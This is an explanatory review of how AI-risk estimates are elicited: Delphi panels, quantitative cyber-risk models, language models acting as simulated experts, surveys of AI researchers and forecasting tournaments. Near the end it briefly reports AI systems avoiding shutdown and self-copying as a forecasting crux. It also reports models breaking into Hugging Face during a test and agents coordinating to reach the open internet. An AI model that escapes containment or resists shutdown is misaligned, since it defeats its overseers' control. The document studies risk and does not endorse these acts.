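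Panellists' comments on responsibility show that people who agree on the facts can still give different ratings. One rated governments as minimally responsible for fraud, arguing that a judge isn't responsible for the crimes that come to court. Another raised governments' rating to highly responsible for systems that work worse for some groups, since only governments can set binding standards. A third wanted to hold users more responsible than developers for discrimination, comparing general-purpose AI to a knife, which the manufacturer can make safe only by making it blunt. The survey defined responsibility as a combination of an actor's duty and ability to act and its part in causing the harm, so all three could defend their answers. The team accepts that this disagreement is largely about values and that more data won't settle it.

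The researchers conclude from these ratings that the people most exposed to AI risks are not the ones most responsible for reducing them. They note that this is normal. Airline passengers don't inspect engines, but mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give manufacturers a reason to take care. They argue that AI lacks equivalents and that a developer who slows down for safety loses ground to competitors, so voluntary action won't be enough. The argument is plausible, but it rests more on economics and comparisons with other industries than on the panel's ratings, since the experts didn't assess what any law or policy would achieve.

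The panel judged information, national security and finance to be the most vulnerable of 14 sectors of the economy. Health care got a median of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance. The category covering hotels, restaurants and "other services" was near the bottom, but it also includes civic and religious organisations. A panellist pointed to the 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross, which exposed the personal data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people. The category's low position could therefore mislead charities about their own vulnerability.

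### Forecasters and dam safety

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panellists were experts on AI risk with no proven record as forecasters. They compared the panel's estimates with those from forecasting platforms and found them broadly consistent "within an order of magnitude". That test is very loose, since an estimate of 10% would pass against any figure from 1% to 100%. The forecast they cite is also for a different event, a Metaculus question on whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, which uses a death threshold a thousand times lower than the study's. Forecasting tournaments gave much lower figures, 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for catastrophes on the scale of 800 million deaths, and the researchers rightly say that such figures are hard to compare with theirs. The outside forecasts therefore give the panel's probabilities little support, but they don't directly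 contradict them.

The researchers also argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. On the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* changes "many" to "most established" frameworks. The paper cites two, both American guidelines for dam safety. Engineers can inspect a dam and study past failures, and the guidelines aim to protect the people who live below it. A 10% chance of anything from expensive fraud to human extinction is a different sort of quantity. The researchers also describe 10% as a convenient reference level, not an objective threshold, and say that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. This is hard to reconcile with using 10% to call a risk intolerable. The case for acting on these risks doesn't need the comparison with dams, because even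 a much smaller chance of a million deaths would justify a good deal of effort.

### Funding, authorship and press coverage

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, including the questions, before the experts took part. Two co-authors list the bank as their employer. The researchers say the bank had no influence on how they collected, analysed, interpreted or reported the data. It is hard to see what a bank would gain from the main findings, one of which is that finance is among the most vulnerable sectors.

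The authorship is more unusual, because many of the paper's 188 authors were also panellists. Apart from the core team of five, the authors are credited with contributing to the investigation, and up to two-thirds of the panel may be listed as authors on a report about their own answers. This gives them some interest in the study being well received and makes them unlikely to criticise it. However, the ratings were anonymous, and only the core team designed the study and analysed the results. Publishing the names also partly answers Sackman's complaint about accountability.

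The most detailed published criticism so far comes from the panellists. To its credit, the team printed their objections to the money threshold, the gap in the scale and the missing baseline in the supplement.

Press reports have been less careful. The news site AInauten, in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, reported a one in five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause "mass harm killing millions" within five years. The experts gave no such estimate. Their figure of about 21% also includes financial losses and intangible harms that need not involve deaths, and the survey results don't separate deaths from other harms. AInauten did warn readers that the numbers are opinion, not measurement. The trade publication PPC Land, in *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, presented the study as correcting a debate preoccupied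 with science fiction, although the two risks the experts gave the highest chance of catastrophe were dangerous capabilities and weapons.

On the project's chart page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings*, each bar shows the average share of points that experts put on the worst level, "Catastrophic". The page describes the bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", but no expert chose a single level. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities therefore doesn't mean that about a fifth of the experts expect a catastrophe and the rest don't. The average would be the same if every expert had put 21.5% of their points on that level.

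## Other Delphi panels on AI, and panels of simulated experts

The 272-expert panel rated how bad AI risks could get. Other researchers have used the Delphi method to ask what governments and companies should do about AI, or to get numbers for a calculation. Some now ask language models that simulate experts.

### A panel on ethics and human rights

In *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023) hoped experts would agree on the most pressing issues and on which remedies should come first. They invited 231 experts and ran three rounds between October 2019 and October 2020, receiving 41, 26 and 43 usable responses.

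In the first round, experts answered open questions about the three issues they considered most important, the existing ways of dealing with them, and what they would do instead. They mentioned lack of transparency 19 times, privacy and discrimination 17 times each, and the "awakening" of AI twice. In the second round, experts rated 52 possible remedies from 1 to 5 for desirability, feasibility and probability. The team averaged the three scores for each remedy and, in the third round, asked experts to pick three of the 15 remedies with the highest averages.

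The votes were widely scattered. Methods for testing AI systems got 16 votes, guidelines for developers got 13 and dialogue with stakeholders got 10. An even split would have given each remedy about eight. Experts who chose the same remedy also disagreed about who should carry it out. For testing, their suggestions included "global experts", "Europe" and "industries". Stahl and colleagues concluded that the panel had reached no consensus, which they had not expected.

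Their two explanations are that "AI" covers such different technologies that experts may have had different things in mind, and that some of the issues, such as inequality, are wider social problems that AI policy may not be able to resolve. The issues and remedies also depend on each other. For instance, a law may rely on technical standards, so ranking one above the other makes little sense.

Both explanations are plausible, but the study's design probably contributed. Two experts could support all 15 remedies and still each pick a different three. The methods section doesn't define consensus, so it's unclear what result would have counted as agreement. The team also had to keep responses anonymous even to itself and couldn't link one person's answers across rounds, so nobody knows whether the feedback changed anyone's mind.

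The scoring may also explain why no legislation reached the top 15, the result that surprised the researchers most. If experts gave a new law 5 for desirability, 3 for feasibility and 2 for probability, its average would be 3.3. It would rank below an education campaign that scored 4 on all three, even though the experts wanted the law more. Experts couldn't vote for the laws in the third round because the laws had already been dropped. The study is therefore only weak evidence that experts don't want AI laws.

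### A policy Delphi on European AI governance

Ojanen and colleagues set out to map disagreement about European AI policy. Their paper appeared in December 2025, but the panel answered in 2024. Of the 203 people invited, 29 took part. The first round had 22 participants and the second had 19, with 12 people taking part in both. Most participants were academics, think tank staff or EU officials. Only two responses in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

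Panellists rated many statements about the future by how likely and how desirable they were. Over the next ten years, 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up, and 86% considered this undesirable. While 86% wanted robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade, only about a quarter thought it likely. Most (80%) opposed continued reliance on self-regulation by industry. Asked what would keep the EU's AI Act from going out of date, 84% rated money and staff for enforcement as important, compared with 61% for a definition of AI that isn't tied to particular technologies.

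The panel was divided on whether the EU should regulate the chips and computing power behind AI (58% for, 21% against), whether EU rules would spread to other countries, and whether international cooperation should concentrate on the most advanced systems. Panellists gave similar scores for the overall risk from AI, but their comments showed that some were thinking of near-term harm to society and others of threats to human existence.

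Ojanen and colleagues' definition of agreement allowed them to combine neutral answers with those at an adjacent point on the scale, so some of the agreement they report is weaker than it sounds. For example, they report high agreement (82%) that severe restrictions on larger AI models were "neutral to unlikely", but 41% of the panel called such restrictions unlikely and another 41% chose the midpoint.

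This panel was much keener on regulation than the ethics panel. Expert opinion may have changed, since ChatGPT came out and the EU agreed its AI Act between the two studies. The questions also differed. Ojanen and colleagues asked how to enforce a law that already existed, whereas the ethics panel's scores penalised laws that seemed unlikely to pass. Ojanen and colleagues also warn that having so few people from industry may have made their panel more favourable to regulation. We can't tell from two small panels with different questions which explanation matters most.

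### Panels that supply numbers for risk models

A risk model breaks a harm into parts, estimates each part and calculates the total. The approach comes from engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, which split a catastrophic failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities.

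Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The lead authors work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Each of their models has four factors:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 attackers who each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success would cause $20 million of damage a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by a fifth, the total would roughly double, to $41 million.

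The team splits the probability of success further into steps. It picks the objectives an attacker must achieve in a given scenario from a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 broad objectives, and each one becomes a step. Experts estimate the chance that the attacker completes each step, assuming they have completed the one before, and the model multiplies these chances together.

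The researchers first used incident data and expert review to set a baseline for each factor, assuming that AI gives attackers no real help. They then asked a panel how the factors would change as AI improves, measuring improvement by published tests of AI systems' security skills. For example, an expert might be asked to estimate how many attackers there would be if an AI could solve a certain test problem but nothing harder.

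The team approached 43 security specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Even so, each person had to make about 50 estimates in each of two rounds of the IDEA protocol. Superforecasters ran an online workshop between the rounds.

To combine the answers, the researchers turned each expert's ranges into probability distributions and ran a simulation many times. Each run picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and calculated the harm. The results form a distribution of annual harm. Because each run uses only one expert's answers, the method avoids the mixing problem in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*.

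The mean can still depend heavily on a few very high estimates. In the ransomware scenario, the mean of the distribution was above its 75th percentile. The experts also differed far more about the number of attackers and the amount of damage than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%.

### What decomposition makes easier to check

People can check a decomposed estimate one factor at a time. A critic who thinks the total is too high can say which factor is wrong, and police records or incident reports may provide evidence about that factor even if no data exist for the total. Murray and colleagues also found mistakes that a single figure would have hidden. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same estimate however capable the AI was.

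An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's has some reason to be less certain of it. The researchers therefore tested whether each expert gave wider ranges for the answers on which they were furthest from the group. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 among experts, so some hardly adjusted their confidence. The correlation doesn't show who was right, because the whole group could be wrong.

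### How errors and gaps carry through

Multiplying estimates can turn modest errors into large ones. If an attack has six steps and each has a 70% chance of success, the attack succeeds 12% of the time. An expert who estimates 80% for every step gets 26%, more than twice as much. If the same expert also overestimates the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per successful attack by 50% each, the estimate of annual harm is about 7.5 times too high.

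How much this matters depends on whether the errors are related. Suppose each of the four factors is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by a factor of four. If they all come from the same mistake, such as overrating what AI can do, the total is wrong by a factor of 16. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume the parameters are independent and that this is rarely justified. Asking experts how the parameters are related would take a lot of work, since ten parameters form 45 pairs.

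The width of a range can also change the result. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues calculated the mean from the lowest, most likely and highest values:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

In the models for two of the nine scenarios, the AI of autumn 2025 reduced expected harm. Part of this apparent reduction came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. They had argued that AI tools might mislead attackers or get in their way, but they had also given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Narrowing a range can lower the mean even when the most likely value stays the same. For example, if the most likely damage is $1 million, limits of $0.1 million and $7.9 million give a mean of $2 million, but limits of $0.5 million and $1.5 million give a mean of $1 million.

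Leaving out a pathway always makes the total too low, while a wrong number can make it too high or too low. If attackers have a second, unrelated route with a 10% chance of success, the 12% in the example above becomes about 21%. The SaferAI models treat every included step as essential, so they underestimate the risk from attackers who can skip one. The team also favoured scenarios that had been common in the past, so the models could omit attacks that only become practical with AI.

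For these reasons, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, which they describe as a starting point for criticism. That is sensible, particularly as AI systems have improved a good deal since the team ran the models. The models' structure may stay useful for longer than the figures, because other people can replace one estimate without starting again.

Jackson and colleagues want such models for biological and other weapons, and for some forms of loss of control. They point out that classical risk assessment requires engineers to identify in advance how a system could fail, which is much harder for general-purpose AI than for a reactor. Loss of control also lacks the incident data used to set a baseline in the cyber models, so almost every number would have to come from judgement. A model could still show which step two experts disagree about, but its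 total would be no more reliable than the guesses multiplied to produce it.

### Language models as panellists

Nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, more than most specialists would agree to provide, so SaferAI also used simulated experts. These are usually copies of one language model with different instructions. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 simulated experts, all run on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with 40 roles divided among them, such as economist or policy analyst. Murray and colleagues wrote five descriptions of security specialists for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave each copy the baseline figures and told it to work through the test problem before estimating.

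In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) automated the whole procedure. Each simulated expert received a role, a description of the Delphi process, the evidence and the question. It then gave an estimate with a range and reasons. Another copy of the model acted as facilitator. Lorenz and Fritz compared the results with those of human panels, as Murray and colleagues had done for their ransomware scenario.

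| Comparison | Estimate | Simulated experts against humans |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Probabilities in the ransomware scenario | 6% apart on average, 15% at most |
| Murray and colleagues | Numbers of attackers and attempts, and damage | Up to 70% lower |
| Lorenz and Fritz | Chance that an attacker with AI help succeeds at one task | 5.0 points apart (GPT-5.1), 12.8 points apart (Claude Opus 4.1) |
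| Lorenz and Fritz | Sea-level rise from melting ice sheets by 2050, with high warming | About 65 mm against 120 mm |

The models came closest to the human experts on probabilities and did worse on open-ended quantities and distant dates. Because the factors are multiplied, the gaps compound. Human experts expected AI to increase total harm from ransomware much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much.

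The 5.0-point result is GPT-5.1's distance from the nearer of two human panels that SaferAI had asked the same question. Those panels differed from each other by 16.6 points on average, so GPT-5.1 must have been at least 11.6 points from the other one. Agreement with one panel can't show much when the panels disagree this widely. The comparisons also overlap, because both cyber comparisons by Lorenz and Fritz use SaferAI's human panels, and Fritz is a co-author of the SaferAI report.

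Lorenz and Fritz also checked the simulated experts against known answers, by hiding one AI system's score on a security test and asking the experts to predict it from other systems' scores. The two leading models were wrong by about five or six percentage points on average, while averaging the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. This is good evidence that the models can use the information they receive. But a test score is much easier to predict than the behaviour of criminals, and the simulated experts' ranges contained the actual score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

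### Why copies of one model are not independent

Averaging helps when people make different mistakes. If the typical error is the same for everyone and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, a panel of *n* is worth this many independent experts:

effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Human specialists who read the same reports share some errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, a panel of nine is worth about 2.6 independent experts. For copies of one model, the correlation could easily be much higher. At 0.9, a panel of 50 is worth 1.1 experts, and adding another thousand copies would make almost no difference. Nobody has measured these correlations for estimates of AI catastrophe, where there are no right answers to compare with.

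The available evidence suggests that assigned roles add little variety. Lorenz and Fritz replaced their five security specialists with five identical "superforecasters", and the panel's average estimates changed by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude. In another test, they measured how much the simulated experts disagreed before and after seeing the summary of the panel's answers.

| Difference between estimates | Before feedback | After feedback |
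|---|---|---|
| Different roles, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same role, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Copies of one model almost stop disagreeing after a single exchange, so their consensus is very weak evidence. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) ends after a fixed number of rounds rather than when the panel agrees. This avoids treating agreement as a sign of success, but no human supervises the process, so nobody would notice if the simulated experts shared a misunderstanding.

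Lorenz and Fritz found one such misunderstanding. According to their briefing on ransomware, 30% of victims pay, and those victims pay an average of $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by victims who pay, but four of the five experts on the GPT-5.1 panel and four of the five on the Claude panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. Using models from different companies therefore didn't prevent the error. The researchers investigated because the results differed from those of the human panel, and a team with only simulated experts might have taken the agreement between the two models as confirmation.

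When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. A human panel would have needed weeks to answer again. Simulated experts could therefore help researchers test a questionnaire before real experts see it, or find out which evidence an estimate depends on. For example, adding ice-sheet observations published after the original sea-level study lowered GPT-5.1's median estimates by 11% to 28%.

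Using simulated experts instead of people for the final numbers is harder to justify. In eight of SaferAI's nine scenarios, the estimates of AI's effect came from copies of one model, and a single human specialist reviewed them for implausible values. A reviewer can spot an obviously wrong figure but is less likely to notice that a whole set of reasonable-looking figures is too low.

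## One-off surveys, forecasting tournaments and adversarial collaborations

Most of the figures people quote about AI risk come from one-off surveys, forecasting tournaments and adversarial collaborations, not from Delphi panels or simulated experts. In a one-off survey, researchers ask many people the same questions once and don't show them each other's answers. In a forecasting tournament, participants compete for rewards by making accurate forecasts and giving useful reasons. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree.

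### Four surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of surveys began in 2016 and covers researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, which polled 2,778 researchers in 2023. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

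The fourth edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the team collected the answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the main results. The team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

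The most quoted question is about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so alarm probably grew less than the doubled median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their answers. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred respondents had said 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%.

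Respondents also estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave this a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 edition, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest. When the team asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the 50% date was 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap reflects how people read questions more than it reflects technology.

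Respondents were split on which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic: 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Support for slowing down may have grown since 2024, though different questions and samples could also explain the change.

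The answers were published after a long delay and predate most of the AI systems now in use. Portfolio notes that the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to.

### The argument over wording and selection

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers criticised the 2023 edition. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them reflected the perspective of people already worried about extinction, and that some required respondents to assume that machines that outperform humans will exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause a catastrophe. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face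 pointed out that the team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior people and those keen to be heard were more likely to reply.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in detail in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. On wording, she explains that the team used four different questions and assigned them at random. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to some questions, but it can't explain the result, because the versions with no such assumption got much the same answers. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer. AI Impacts concedes that it isn't clear what respondents had in mind, and that literal extinction may account for only a small part of their figures.

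The reply on selection bias is the strongest part. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and the team offered respondents $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. The team also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This group is unlikely to include activists, and its median answer was also 5%.

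This check shows that worried people didn't produce the median by answering in large numbers, but it can't show what the 85% who never answered would have said. It also implies that the headline figure would be the same if it came entirely from people who had barely considered the subject. Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Grace doesn't really dispute this. She argues that the answers are rough guesses but that they refute the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried, and the survey supports her on that point.

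Some critics also object that part of the funding came from groups that promote effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes extinction risk seriously. Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find and that a lot of it goes to respondents. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a researcher's own interests can shape a questionnaire without pressure from a funder. Publishing the questions is a better defence, because anyone can read them and run a survey with different ones.

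### What other people say, and what they say unprompted

A team at University College London asked researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports sorting 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of them, other misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8%, jobs in 7.1% and existential risk in 3.4%.

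The last figure depends on how the answers were coded. Another 4.0% mentioned the control or alignment of AI, and 1.0% mentioned human disempowerment, which would have counted under the AI Impacts question. Some answers fell under several headings, so at most 8.4% mentioned any of the three. AI Impacts puts this survey's response rate at 4%, so selection bias is at least as much of a concern here as in AI Impacts' own survey.

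The two results are compatible, because someone can see a 10% chance of disaster in the distant future and still worry most about fake videos this year. The AI Impacts respondents ranked their concerns similarly. When asked about scenarios for the next 30 years, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Karanam is right that few researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but an open question about their biggest worry doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is.

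People who work on preventing catastrophe give much higher probabilities. In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The high median is unsurprising, because people who think the risk is negligible are unlikely to make a career of reducing it. The range is more informative, because it shows wide disagreement among people who move in the same circles. They disagree partly because they interpret "disempowerment" differently. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but permanent disempowerment much higher, and another didn't count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence as disempowerment.

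*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard event, which used a question adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range, higher than in the AI Impacts survey. The main reason is probably that people had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, but the organisers had also added a phrase to the question, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked it more than two years later.

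Surveys also leave out people who won't give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put the risk at 60% to 80%, others called it low, and a third group said that nobody knew enough to estimate it. A median would exclude the third group, even though its members have a definite view about the evidence.

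### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half experts, some of whom specialised in AI. They forecast in four stages: alone, in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, in mixed teams, and after reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-range forecasts and for writing good explanations of their own.

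Hadshar gives the median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction from AI. Catastrophe means more than 10% of people die within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
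| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 still differed eightfold after months of discussion and prizes for persuasion. The teams' written reasons show which disagreements remained. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Others replied that an AI could use biological weapons or technologies nobody has invented yet, and might need to succeed only once.

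They also disagreed about whether advanced AI would arrive in time to matter. After the tournament, the organisers surveyed participants about what the risk would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Only some responded, so the starting figures differ slightly from those above.

| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
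| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The gap between the groups narrows only slightly if we assume that AGI arrives, but much more if we extend the forecast by a century. This suggests that the groups disagree mainly about how quickly things would go wrong after AGI arrives. The ratios are rough because this follow-up had only 23 experts and offered no incentives.

The tournament is better evidence of considered opinion than a 15-minute survey, because participants spent a long time on it and had to explain their reasoning. It is unclear whether it is better evidence of the risk itself. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-term political and economic questions, and Hadshar notes that there is little evidence about how well their skill carries over to technical subjects or distant dates. The forecasts also stopped in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released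 ChatGPT.

### A panel that answers every month

The same institute now runs a continuing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public every month. When the same people answer repeatedly, changes in the results are more likely to reflect changed opinions than differences in who was sampled. The panel also answers many questions about the next few years, and the institute can later score those forecasts.

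*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in the April and May 2026 wave, experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI and superforecasters gave 2047, both on the assumption that it arrives before 2100. The survey's demanding definition required AI to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The two groups' dates barely differ, so different AGI timelines can't be the main reason they disagree about extinction, at least now.

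Individual panellists differ from one another much more than the group medians do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 question on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

The wording of one question also led to a reporting error. The panel's organisers first announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that launched the panel, and the institute corrected its report. The question had asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the closest description of events. An expert who felt certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter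 of colleagues to call it rapid, would still answer 25%.

### Looking for a question that would change minds

After the tournament, the institute tried to find out why the two sides hadn't moved. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community. For eight weeks the participants read, forecast, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

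Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take notice after OpenAI released GPT-4.

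The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. Most of these questions had to have an answer by 2030. The team measured how much each answer would change one person's estimate, and how much it would narrow the gap between a sceptic's estimate and a concerned participant's. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The team expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

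A little probability theory helps explain why the figure is so low. A consistent forecaster's present estimate already takes account of both possible answers:

estimate now = P(yes) × estimate if yes + P(no) × estimate if no

Suppose two people agree that a crux has a 20% chance of a "yes". The numbers are invented.

| | Now | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 41% | 21% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3% | 0.5% |
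| Gap in points | 24 | 38 | 20.5 |

Both people would learn a lot from the answer. A "yes" would widen the gap between them to 38 points and a "no" would narrow it to 20.5, so the expected gap is 0.2 × 38 + 0.8 × 20.5 = 24 points, the same as today. No crux can be expected to narrow the gap if the two people agree on the chance of a "yes" and neither answer would make the sceptic the more worried of the two.

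A crux can bring the concerned person and the sceptic closer on average only if they expect different answers to it. Suppose the concerned person gives "yes" a 50% chance, and would put the risk at 35% after a "yes" and 15% after a "no". The sceptic gives "yes" a 10% chance, and would put the risk at 5.5% or 0.5%. An observer who puts the chance of "yes" at 30% would expect the gap between their risk estimates to shrink from 24 points to 19, because the answer will surprise at least one of them. Experts and superforecasters in the tournament often agreed about short-term developments in AI, so few cruxes of this kind were available.

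The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. The sceptics wanted this evidence because they distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real events. More than three years later, such events have begun to occur. Insider.gr, in a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test and that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. A new round with the same 22 people would show whether the sceptics do respond to such events.

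The sceptics based their forecasts on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group drew on what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

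The medians were 30% for sceptics and 40% for the concerned group when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Rosenberg and colleagues changed the period and the outcomes together, so this comparison can't show which change brought the groups closer. The follow-up to the tournament, which changed only the deadline, from 2100 to 2200, suggests that the longer period explains a good part of the narrowing.

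### Is it just unfamiliarity?

Field proposes a different explanation. The opinions of the experts he surveyed fell into two clusters. Some experts see AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expect advanced AI to act more like an agent, with a drive to preserve itself. The first group knew less about the literature on AI safety. For example, 41% of experts less familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that people can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew the term well or fairly well.

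Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not having read the arguments. His data are also consistent with the reverse, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Some of the correlations are also weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like resources and survival, had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. That accounts for about 5% of the variation in the belief.

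Field also ran a small experiment that randomly assigned respondents to read one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention AGI. Opinions hardly changed in any group. A short passage is a weak test, but the adversarial collaboration was a much stronger one. Its sceptics spent 80 hours on the subject, could summarise the other side's arguments well, and still held their original views at the end. Unfamiliarity may explain why some conference authors dismiss the risk, but it doesn't explain the views of the best-informed sceptics.

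### The results side by side

| Design | Respondents | Outcome | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, Grace and colleagues | AI researchers (1,321 answered this question) | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 2023 | Median 5% |
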